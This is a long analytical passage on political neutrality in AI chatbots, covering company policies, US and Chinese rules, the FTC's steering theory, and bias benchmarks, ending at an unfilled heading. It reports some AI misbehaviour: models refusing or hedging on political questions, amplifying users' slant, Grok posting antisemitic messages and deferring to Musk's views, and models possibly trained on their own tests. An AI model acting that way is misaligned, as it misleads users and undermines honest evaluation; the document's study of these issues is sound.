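Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of deep disagreements. Under it, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Claude should also be able to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold it would recognise.

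If a user asks Claude for its opinion, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence differs from one of OpenAI's sample replies on affirmative action, in which the model says it has no opinions on the subject. The difference matters for honesty if models have something like credences in the behavioural sense.

The constitution limits reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people don't want to hear it. This rule is close to the epistemic criterion. It also seems to assume permissivism, at least in the ordinary sense that informed people can disagree without being unreasonable. Anthropic and the model still have to judge which disagreements are of this kind.

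Anthropic also asks Claude to treat moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open factual ones, and to spread its confidence over different moral views instead of adopting one fixed theory. A model that did this would have moral credences, so it might be 60% confident that euthanasia should be legal and still not mention the figure. The company's case for silence rests partly on scale, since a model that nudged everyone towards its own view could make a whole society's opinions more alike. The case doesn't assume that moral questions have no answers.

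In November 2025 Anthropic published some of the character traits it had used to train Claude on politics. One was to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and another was professional reticence on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration. The first trait is reasonable for questions about values but risky for questions of fact. If one party accepts a well-supported claim and the other rejects it, a model that states the claim plainly may sound partisan, so training could teach it to hedge.

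Anthropic's published standing instructions for Claude were more specific in late 2025. When a user asked for a persuasive essay, Claude was to present the case the position's defenders would make, then end with opposing views or factual disputes. It was to refuse only if the position was extreme, such as support for targeted political violence. If a user demanded a one-word answer on a complex controversy, Claude could refuse the format and explain why, whereas OpenAI's model would flip a coin to choose its answer.

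The added paragraph of opposing views helps readers who don't know that someone asked for a one-sided essay. It is less useful to a student practising for a debate, who already knows the essay is one-sided. Developers can adjust Claude's defaults for uses like debate practice, within limits set by Anthropic.

Mowshowitz describes the broader contrast as one between rules and character, with OpenAI relying on principles of action and Anthropic on virtues. On controversial topics, the two approaches mostly lead to the same default answer. They differ on questions nobody foresaw, where OpenAI's model has to find the applicable rule and Anthropic's has to determine what a fair-minded professional would do.

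### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's much shorter public guidance for its Gemini app says that Gemini should offer a wide range of viewpoints on questions that primary facts or authoritative sources can't settle, unless the user asks for a particular viewpoint. This test works well for whether the Earth is flat, but it is harder to apply when authoritative sources conflict, as they do over the minimum wage. In 2024, Google also restricted which election questions Gemini would answer and sent users to its search engine for the rest. OpenAI considers this kind of refusal an agenda in itself because it tacitly supports the status quo.

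When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue without passing judgment. The announcement gave no method for deciding which issues have two sides. Anyone could also download and retrain Llama 4, so Meta had little control over the viewpoints of products that others built with it.

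In standing instructions published in July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot, Grok, to look for sources representing all parties, to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the last instruction within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Later that month, after users noticed Grok looking up Musk's opinions before answering, the company told it to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

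These instructions come closest to a steadfast view, because they asked the model to reach its own conclusion even when respected sources disagreed. But even if the model discounts the media, its own analysis depends on training that xAI chose. A later instruction, which matched Anthropic's position, allowed Grok to ignore a user's requested format if it forced a partisan reply to a subjective political question.

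| Company | Default stance | Main exceptions | Who may override the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective, and generally no stance on moral questions (2025) | Grave rights violations and questions without moral ambiguity | Users and developers, by explicit request |
| Anthropic | Balanced information, with opinions usually withheld | Questions with clear evidence | Developers, within limits; users can ask for one side's case |
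| Google | A range of views where authoritative sources can't settle the matter | Some election questions, which Gemini declined (2024) | Users, by asking for a perspective |
| Meta | Both sides, without judgment (2025) | None stated in the announcement | Anyone who retrains a downloaded model |
| xAI | The model's own analysis of varied sources (2025) | Questions worded to force a partisan reply | Developers, through their own instructions |

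### Rules for models the US government buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

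Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this condition by disclosing its standing instructions, specifications or test results, so a model with an openly stated viewpoint could qualify.

The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Contracts for language models now have to include the two principles. Vendors must at least provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of how they built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as details of the training or of tests for political bias. These documents would help an official find a deliberate slant, but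 they wouldn't reveal one that the model picked up from its training text without the company noticing.

The order applies only to government purchases, so a company could sell a different model to everyone else. But making two versions costs money, so a vendor that wants federal contracts has a reason to train its main model to the order's standard.

### The Federal Trade Commission and hidden steering

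The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has proposed a theory that would cover commercial chatbots too. In December 2025, Trump ordered it to explain how the law on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The order gave it 90 days (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026), but the commission published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. It approved the nine-page text 2–0 (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, 2026).

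Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) and Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), two law firms' summaries, set out the main steps of the argument:

1. AI companies market their products as giving the best and most reliable answer they can.
2. A business deceives consumers if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something material.
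3. If a company secretly steers its model away from a correct answer, users who believed the marketing may be misled in this way.
4. So secret steering can break the law.

A company can avoid the problem by telling users what its model aims at. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) explains that the notice must be clear, prominent, and strong enough to correct any contrary impression from the marketing. As with federal purchases, then, a company could sell a chatbot with a libertarian or socialist viewpoint if it disclosed that viewpoint.

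This argument applies most naturally to the developer in OpenAI's example, whose chatbot argues against affirmative action without telling anyone why. It also applies, less obviously, to OpenAI's own neutrality. OpenAI publishes the rule that its models should generally take no stance on euthanasia, but few users will read it. If a reasonable user expects the best available answer to every question, a long document on another website may not be a prominent enough notice.

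The theory works best when a company steers its model away from a known correct answer. If a company trained its model to say that vaccines cause autism, the FTC could compare that claim with the evidence. It couldn't do this for a verdict on euthanasia, or for a credence of 0.63 instead of 0.90 that a $17 minimum wage would cause job losses.

The FTC also argues in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that steering can be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. It says the Colorado law appears to force companies to change their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict.

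The policy statement was a draft, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that policy statements are the least binding form of agency guidance. The commission took comments until 31 July, when three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), filed a joint response.

### China's official viewpoint

Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned them from producing content that undermines national unity or encourages people to overthrow the state. The same rules require companies to make answers more accurate and reliable.

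A 2024 technical standard required companies to keep a list of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those tested. Companies also had to keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including ones about China's political system and history, and it could refuse no more than 5% of them. Because of the second list, a company could not pass with a model that refused to discuss politics at all.

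OpenAI illustrates the opposite policy with the example of Tiananmen Square. A model asked about the square should describe the 1989 massacre and the censorship of it since. Changing the subject would break OpenAI's rules, and so would describing the square's history without mentioning the massacre.

The Chinese rules don't correspond to any of the philosophical positions on disagreement, because the state, rather than the evidence, determines the answer. Even if the official answer is right, users can't tell, because they can't hear from anyone who disagrees.

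### Can a model be both truthful and neutral?

The US purchasing order requires models to be truth-seeking and neutral, and most of the companies want the same. Whether a model can be both depends on what neutrality means.

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.95 in a claim that one party accepts and the other rejects. If neutrality means pleasing both parties equally, a model would have to move towards 0.5 and mislead everyone. If it means applying the same standards of evidence whichever party benefits, the model can report 0.95 and be both truthful and neutral. The American order is coherent only under the second meaning. Its wording allows this reading, since it prohibits manipulating answers in favour of a dogma but doesn't prohibit answers that happen to help one side.

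The conflict is smaller on an open question, because a model can truthfully report the whole range from 0.63 to 0.90 without favouring Ben or Clara. It is smaller still in pure disagreements about values, because a model can describe each position accurately without endorsing one.

Stray is more sceptical, because a speaker can deceive people using only true facts by choosing which ones to mention, so accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness. Stray also considers "objectivity" too incoherent to be useful, which is a problem for OpenAI's default. Neutrality can't mean having no effect on people's beliefs either, because a model would then have to lie to stop a user from changing their mind. These are good objections to equating neutrality with truthfulness, but they don't show that the two conflict, since a model can state facts accurately and also choose them fairly.

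The American order creates its own difficulty by naming some dogmas in advance. Its list of ideas associated with diversity, equity and inclusion includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Experiments can partly answer whether unconscious bias affects hiring, and a truth-seeking model has to report their results whatever they are. The order's defenders can reply that a model may discuss the subject when a user asks. But a vendor that fears losing a contract might train its model to play down findings that support these ideas, and the order names no opposing dogma that would give vendors the same reason to play down findings against them.

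An official usually can't tell from a single answer whether a model has followed the evidence or a slant, because either could lead it to report a credence of 0.95. To find out, the official would have to compare answers to many questions, including some on which the evidence favours the other party.

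## How is political balance measured, and how do current models score?

An official needs a measure of political balance to tell a slanted model from one that follows the evidence. Companies and researchers have published several since 2025. Their results differ partly because the measures use different definitions of neutrality.

### Can a model be fully neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it. Anyone who recommends neutrality already endorses values such as tolerance and civility, so the ideal itself isn't neutral. The political spectrum has no neutral point either, because the moderate views between left and right are also political positions. Silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even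 if a model were neutral, nobody could confirm it, because the effects of its answers are uncertain and outsiders can't see what its developers intended.

They also argue that companies train models on text and ratings from people who have political views. They add that a model could be neutral on average and still give a slanted answer to a particular user, because it chooses its words partly at random.

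These arguments show that neutrality always depends on a chosen standard, but not that a model must fail every standard. A model can weigh evidence the same way whichever party benefits, even though no neutral midpoint exists. But it still needs some way of weighing evidence, and if permissivism is true, other reasonable people would weigh the evidence differently.

Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these approaches to the question of whether Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17.

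| Approximation | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model mentions a related fact, such as the current minimum of $7.25 | The fact may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all the reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as slanted | A labelled slant can still influence people |
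| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable requests alike | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's politics | It reinforces what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | The company publishes what it knows about the model's slant | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with many different slants compete | Users face contradictory answers |

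Some of these approximations of neutrality conflict. Under reflective neutrality, a model would give a union organiser and a restaurant owner different answers about the minimum wage, which uniform neutrality rules out. A model's score on a test of one approximation is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on a test of another.

Fisher and colleagues also tested four models that are now long out of date. On 150 political questions, each worded 20 ways, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so about 21% of the time. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave direct answers 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time.

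GPT-4o also labelled the replies, including its own, so its lead may partly result from how it labelled them. The scores also depend on which questions the researchers had decided were open, because presenting several views counted as a success on those questions and a failure on the others. Anyone who measures balance has to make that decision, whether or not they state it.

### Asking for both sides of an argument

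Uniform neutrality is the easiest approximation to test, because a researcher only has to reverse the politics of a request and compare the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a test, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Some requests are for a persuasive essay or a funny story, others for a summary of supporting research or the model's own opinion.

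Another model then grades each pair of replies. It mainly judges even-handedness, which means that both replies are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request.

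The table shows the results from November 2025 and two from a year when all these companies released newer models. Anthropic found that standing instructions can noticeably change a model's score.

| Model | Reported | Tested with standing instructions? | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Yes | 95% |
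| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | Yes | 66% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | No | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | 98.3% |

The 2026 scores come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report Anthropic published with the model. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 mainly when asked to write humorous stories with a political point or to convince the user of something. It also refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has updated the test since 2025, so the older and newer scores aren't strictly comparable. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

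In October Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, found no statement of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used, which model had graded them or how large the margin of error was. It ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with a grader from another company, and between 34 and 36 pairs passed. This result can't confirm or refute the 99%, because even a perfect 36 out of 36 is compatible with a model that would pass only about 90% of such pairs in the long run.

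Scores this high leave little room to distinguish between models. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 of the 1,350 and Mythos 5 about 69. Anthropic has published the pairs, so outsiders can repeat the test, but companies can also train their models on it. A model trained this way could do better on these 150 topics than on others.

The test also differs from how people normally use chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the political share was about 10% on Election Day, and that most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where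 a candidate stood. It matters more to these users that Claude picks facts fairly when they haven't asked for a side than that it writes equally good essays for both parties.

People were much more likely to want help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures. A slanted chatbot could do more harm there because voters have fewer other sources to check it against. Yet a test that weights every topic equally, as Anthropic's does, wouldn't count these contests more than the ones voters already know about.

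### Asking slanted questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how much a question's political slant changes a model's answer. The test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. One neutral question is about the US border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the most liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization". OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone, but wants its reasoning, facts and coverage of viewpoints to stay neutral.

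A version of GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on emotional ones. They were least objective on strongly worded liberal questions. A model that follows users too readily can show this pattern without having any fixed opinions, so the result doesn't show that the models were liberal by default.

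A score of 0.107 is hard to interpret on its own. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its own rules on objectivity didn't score zero. The scores are more useful for comparing how well different models follow those rules. Someone who thinks a model should give its opinion when asked would not count doing so as a fault. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, although a model that answers from search results can be slanted by its choice of sources.

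OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 100 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. In a billion replies, 0.01% would be 100,000.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can score the same model differently. A model that enthusiastically agreed with every user could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because users on both sides would get equally committed replies, but OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying the users' slant. Anthropic's measure of opposing views would detect some of this behaviour, but even the top scorer on that measure in November 2025, Opus 4.1, acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its replies. A low score isn't always a fault, since many of the requests were to argue for one side.

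OpenAI has since replaced the models it tested. In a small experiment, The Stochastic Parrot found stronger signs of unequal treatment in the newer GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested, but it tested far too few pairs to estimate how common the problem is.

### Models as graders

Companies use models as graders because people would take too long to read thousands of replies from every new model. To check the method, Anthropic had other models grade some of the pairs that Sonnet 4.5 had graded. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

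These figures are high partly because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. The models agreed more often than that, but much of their agreement would be expected by chance.

Agreement between model graders also doesn't establish that they are accurate, because models from different companies tend to make the same errors. If several of them treat one party's arguments as more natural, they may all miss the same slant. Human graders with opposite politics would disagree more often, and some of their disagreement would show which replies look unfair to which side.

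The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude graded such pairs as failures because the model hadn't done what the user asked. GPT-5 also tolerated larger differences in how persuasive the two replies were. Claude's standard seems better for this test, since a user who gets a vague paragraph instead of an essay has been treated worse. But because the graders disagreed, Llama 4's score of 66% depends partly on which model did the grading.

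When Claude graded models for even-handedness, it gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than Anthropic's own models, which is evidence against simple favouritism. But Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so a mistaken idea of even-handedness could affect both the training and the test.

### Pressing for a verdict

A model can treat both sides alike and still favour one of them when a user presses it. Suppose it writes two equally good essays on the $17 minimum wage, and the user then asks how it would vote. The model evades the question at first, but after the user asks twice more, it says it would vote for the rise, and it does so in nearly every such conversation. Anthropic's test includes some requests for opinions, but it covers only one reply to one short request, so a preference that appears on the third attempt wouldn't affect the score.

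Researchers could look for such preferences by giving a model decisions to make. Smolin and Wilder inferred models' credences from bets and choices about medical tests, and the same method would work for policies. For example, researchers could estimate the probability a model assigns to job losses from its advice on whether a county should open a retraining scheme, even if it presented the question as evenly balanced in essays.

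A leaning revealed by such a test wouldn't necessarily be a bias. On a factual question, a model with a credence of 0.8 may be following the evidence. On a moral question, someone can hold a view and still treat both sides fairly, as judges and civil servants do every day. So the objection shows that equal treatment doesn't prove a model has no preference, but a model can have preferences and still treat people equally.

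It would be more worrying if a model's verdicts consistently matched one party's positions, even on some questions where the evidence favours the other party. That pattern would suggest that political loyalty, or something like it, was affecting how the model judged evidence. Neither company's test was designed to detect this, because both score how a model treats the two sides, not whether its conclusions are right.

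### How slanted do answers look to people?

Using human judges avoids the problem of models grading models. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people judge whether a model's reply favoured Democrats or Republicans. On this measure, a reply is neutral if people see no slant in it. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the replies.

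People's judgments of slant can also be biased. Psychologists have often found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side. This could exaggerate the slant that Republicans see, but it should make Democrats see a slant to the right, so it can't easily explain why users overwhelmingly saw a slant to the left.

An accurate answer can also look slanted when only one party accepts the facts. Training models to remove every perceived slant therefore risks making them hedge, as does Anthropic's trait of sounding neither conservative nor liberal. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal can have no slant but leaves the user without an answer.

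### How many views does an answer include?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, measures coverage instead of slant. The researchers ran a study with 1,208 participants and scored each reply by the share of views within the Overton window that it included. This measure corresponds to reasonable pluralism, one of the eight approximations.

Suppose five views about euthanasia fall within the window: the law should allow it for any adult who asks, allow it only for the dying, allow only assisted dying, ban both, or ban both until hospices have more money. A reply that includes three of them scores 0.6, and one that includes four scores 0.8. A model that described only the two most familiar positions would score 0.4, but a test based on pairs of opposites could easily miss the omission.

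However, the score always rises when a reply includes another view, no matter how long the reply gets. Stray and colleagues object that longer answers are harder to read and that adding one group's view can lower another group's approval. Counting views also doesn't measure how well a model presented each one. Like the social criterion, the measure can count a false belief if it is popular enough.

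### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues' own measure, maximum equal approval, takes these trade-offs into account. It records how much each side approves of every reply a model could give to a question. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no other reply would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest to equal.

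Both conditions are necessary. A rude refusal might get the same low approval from everyone, but it isn't on the frontier, because many other replies would please both sides more. A speech for one side may be on the frontier, but the other side will dislike it.

If replies can vary smoothly, the frontier slopes downwards, because one side's approval can rise along it only if the other's falls. It therefore crosses the line of equal approval once, at the neutral reply. With only a few replies to choose from, there may be none that both sides approve of equally. Suppose one reply on the frontier has approval of 0.60 and 0.70 from the two sides, and another has 0.80 and 0.62. The first has the smaller gap, but the second has the higher minimum approval. Stray and colleagues chose the reply with the smallest gap and found that other rules made little difference to their results.

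The study covered 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. The 10 questions on each came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Each question got eight replies. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three on instruction. Two argued for opposite sides, and a "balanced" reply gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs.

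The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. For each reply, they responded to seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale, giving 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted these to a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 as the midpoint and 0.75 meaning "agree". An average of 0.68 therefore means mild approval, not that 68% of people approved.

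| Reply | Approval from the liberal side | Approval from the conservative side | Issues on which it was the neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.70 | 0.64 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.69 | 0.62 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.72 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0 |
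| GPT, conservative case | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0 |

Four of the five models' default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. Grok's were almost equally popular with both sides on average, but less popular with each side than the balanced reply. They reached the frontier on only one issue, compared with 17 for the balanced reply. Grok's answers also leaned towards liberals on abortion and towards conservatives on deportation, which its average does not show. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers pleased conservatives more.

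Participants' approval of the balanced reply was less than 10% lower than their approval of a reply arguing their own side. When they rated fairness instead, the drop was at most 2%. This is encouraging for companies that fear losing customers to partisan chatbots, though people may judge a single reply in a survey differently from a product they would use every day.

The same GPT model produced the largest gap by default and almost none when instructed to give each side a paragraph. This result and the effect of changed prompts on perceived slant suggest that much of the liberal lean comes from presentation, which companies can change without retraining a model. The study tested balanced replies only from GPT, so it doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini would do as well with the same instructions.

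Two large losses also don't show up in the averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for one that took their side. Liberals' approval fell 14% in the same comparison on moving police funding to social services. The balanced replies gave both sides equal room, so Stray and colleagues attribute the losses to people's disapproval of including the other side at all.

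Few participants strongly disliked the balanced replies (4%, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones), but those who did were more likely to complain of false balance. Someone who thinks that abortion kills a child may see a paragraph defending it much as most people would see a paragraph defending slavery. One participant, perhaps on the other side of politics, wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". That participant may have been wrong about vouchers. Someone who complains of false balance is claiming that the question is settled, and counting the complaints can't show whether that claim is right.

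### Which sides count?

Stray and colleagues assumed that each issue has two sides. For issues with more, they suggest grouping people by opinion and including a position when enough people hold it. If an answer has room for three positions, any view shared by a third of the population should be among them. This method represents people in proportion to their numbers, whereas the epistemic criterion includes a view only if someone could reasonably hold it.

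Maximum equal approval gives every included side equal weight, whatever its size. If 90% of a country's people oppose euthanasia, the approval of the other 10% counts as much as the majority's. On a moral question, this seems fairer than OpenAI's 2025 rule, which divides attention partly by how accepted each view is.

Critics of formal equality object that treating a powerful group and an oppressed one alike preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues answer that less powerful groups are often minorities, which benefit from equal weight, and that people frequently disagree about which side has the power. They also think that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information. This is a good answer for a general chatbot with users on every side, but it is less convincing for one that a hospital or a refugee charity provides to help a particular group.

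### Is a balanced answer more likely to be accurate?

Equal treatment is very weak evidence of accuracy. A model that invented one impressive statistic for each side could score well for even-handedness unless the grader checked the statistics. An accurate model could also score badly. For example, if one request asks for research supporting the claim that people are warming the climate and another asks for research against it, an honest model can cite far more in the first reply, so a grader looking for similar strength of evidence might mark it down. The measure works best where the evidence is divided, so someone first has to establish whether it is.

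Approval from both sides could be better evidence that an answer is accurate, because each side has a reason to look for errors that help the other. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments and so push models towards the facts, but leave testing this to future work. The strength of the evidence would depend on how often readers notice errors. Suppose both sides would approve of an accurate answer 70% of the time and of an inaccurate one 60% of the time. Their approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.2, and would raise the credence that the answer is accurate from 0.5 to only 0.54. If they approved of inaccurate answers 20% of the time, the ratio would be 3.5 and the credence would rise to 0.78.

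Readers are most likely to notice errors that hurt their own side. If a model wrote that Congress had last raised the minimum wage in 2015 instead of 2009, few people on either side would have reason to check. The study's ratings also suggest that people don't judge accuracy separately. Participants' answers about approval, bias, fairness and whether a reply summarised the issue well were strongly correlated. Earlier research on news found the same pattern in ratings of accuracy, completeness and honesty. If people form one general impression and use it to answer every question, asking them whether a reply is accurate will add little information.

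Some measures relate more closely to factual accuracy. Anthropic tested whether two Claude models would search the web when asked about the midterms, such as who was running. On more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Searching makes a current answer more likely, but someone still has to compare the answer with an official list of candidates to find out whether it is right.

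Approval from people who hold a view is much better evidence that a model has described the view correctly than that its facts are right. A Catholic bishop can tell whether a reply gives the Catholic case against euthanasia or a weak version of it, and a campaigner for assisted dying can do the same for the other side. If both approve, the model has probably represented their values well. But their approval is no reason to trust its figures on how often relatives pressure dying patients. Researchers would have to check those figures against records from places where assisted dying is legal.

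## Should a model say what it thinks?

Many people who ask a chatbot about euthanasia or the minimum wage want to know what it thinks, as well as what each side argues. A model can tell them what it thinks only if it has a view that stays much the same from one conversation to the next.

### Do models have stable views?

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested models on 107 American controversies, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. The questions came from ProCon, an Encyclopedia Britannica website that collects arguments for both sides. Each prompt described two positions and told the model to choose one. The researchers used six wordings of each question, half of which reversed the order of the positions, and ran each wording 15 times. Five models answered all 107 questions, and four more answered ten on which the first five disagreed strongly. Newer models have since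 replaced all nine.

On 26 questions, the five models' answers were within 10 percentage points of each other. They supported medical aid in dying in 98.9% of replies on average, and opposed the death penalty in 82%. In every reply, they agreed that AI is good for society.

The format gave the models no way to express doubt, so the figure of 98.9% doesn't measure their confidence. A model with a credence of 0.55 could choose the same side every time, and two models with credences of 0.49 and 0.51 could give opposite answers every time.

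The wording may have produced some of the results too. On medical marijuana, the models' answers supported legalisation 83.3% of the time, with almost no difference between models. That is five sixths, which suggests that every model reversed its answer on the same one of the six wordings. A mislabelled question would explain this better than all five models really changing their answers.

On 12 questions, the most and least supportive models were more than 80 percentage points apart. Llama 3.1 405B always supported sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration officers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 2.2% of the time. But some of these gaps come from refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku supported gun control in 98.9% of replies and Claude Opus 4 in 14.4%, mainly because Opus 4 declined to choose in 83.3% of its replies.

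Triedman and Shmatikov then had the models read arguments written by people before answering. Given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. Llama 3.1 405B always condemned the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, after reading only criticisms of it, but condemned it only 6.7% of the time when the researchers added one argument in its favour.

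These are extreme cases. The researchers also scored each model from 0 to 100, counting only the times that arguments reversed its usual answer. A model that started certain and switched completely whenever most of the arguments were against it would score about 33. The five models scored between 5.2 and 7.1 across all the questions, so full reversals were much rarer than these examples suggest.

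Both people and models should sometimes change their minds after reading an argument. But Llama had probably seen the arguments about the health law many times in its training text. Seeing a familiar argument again provides little new evidence, so it shouldn't have moved Llama from near-certain condemnation to near-certain approval.

### Rewording, translation and pressure

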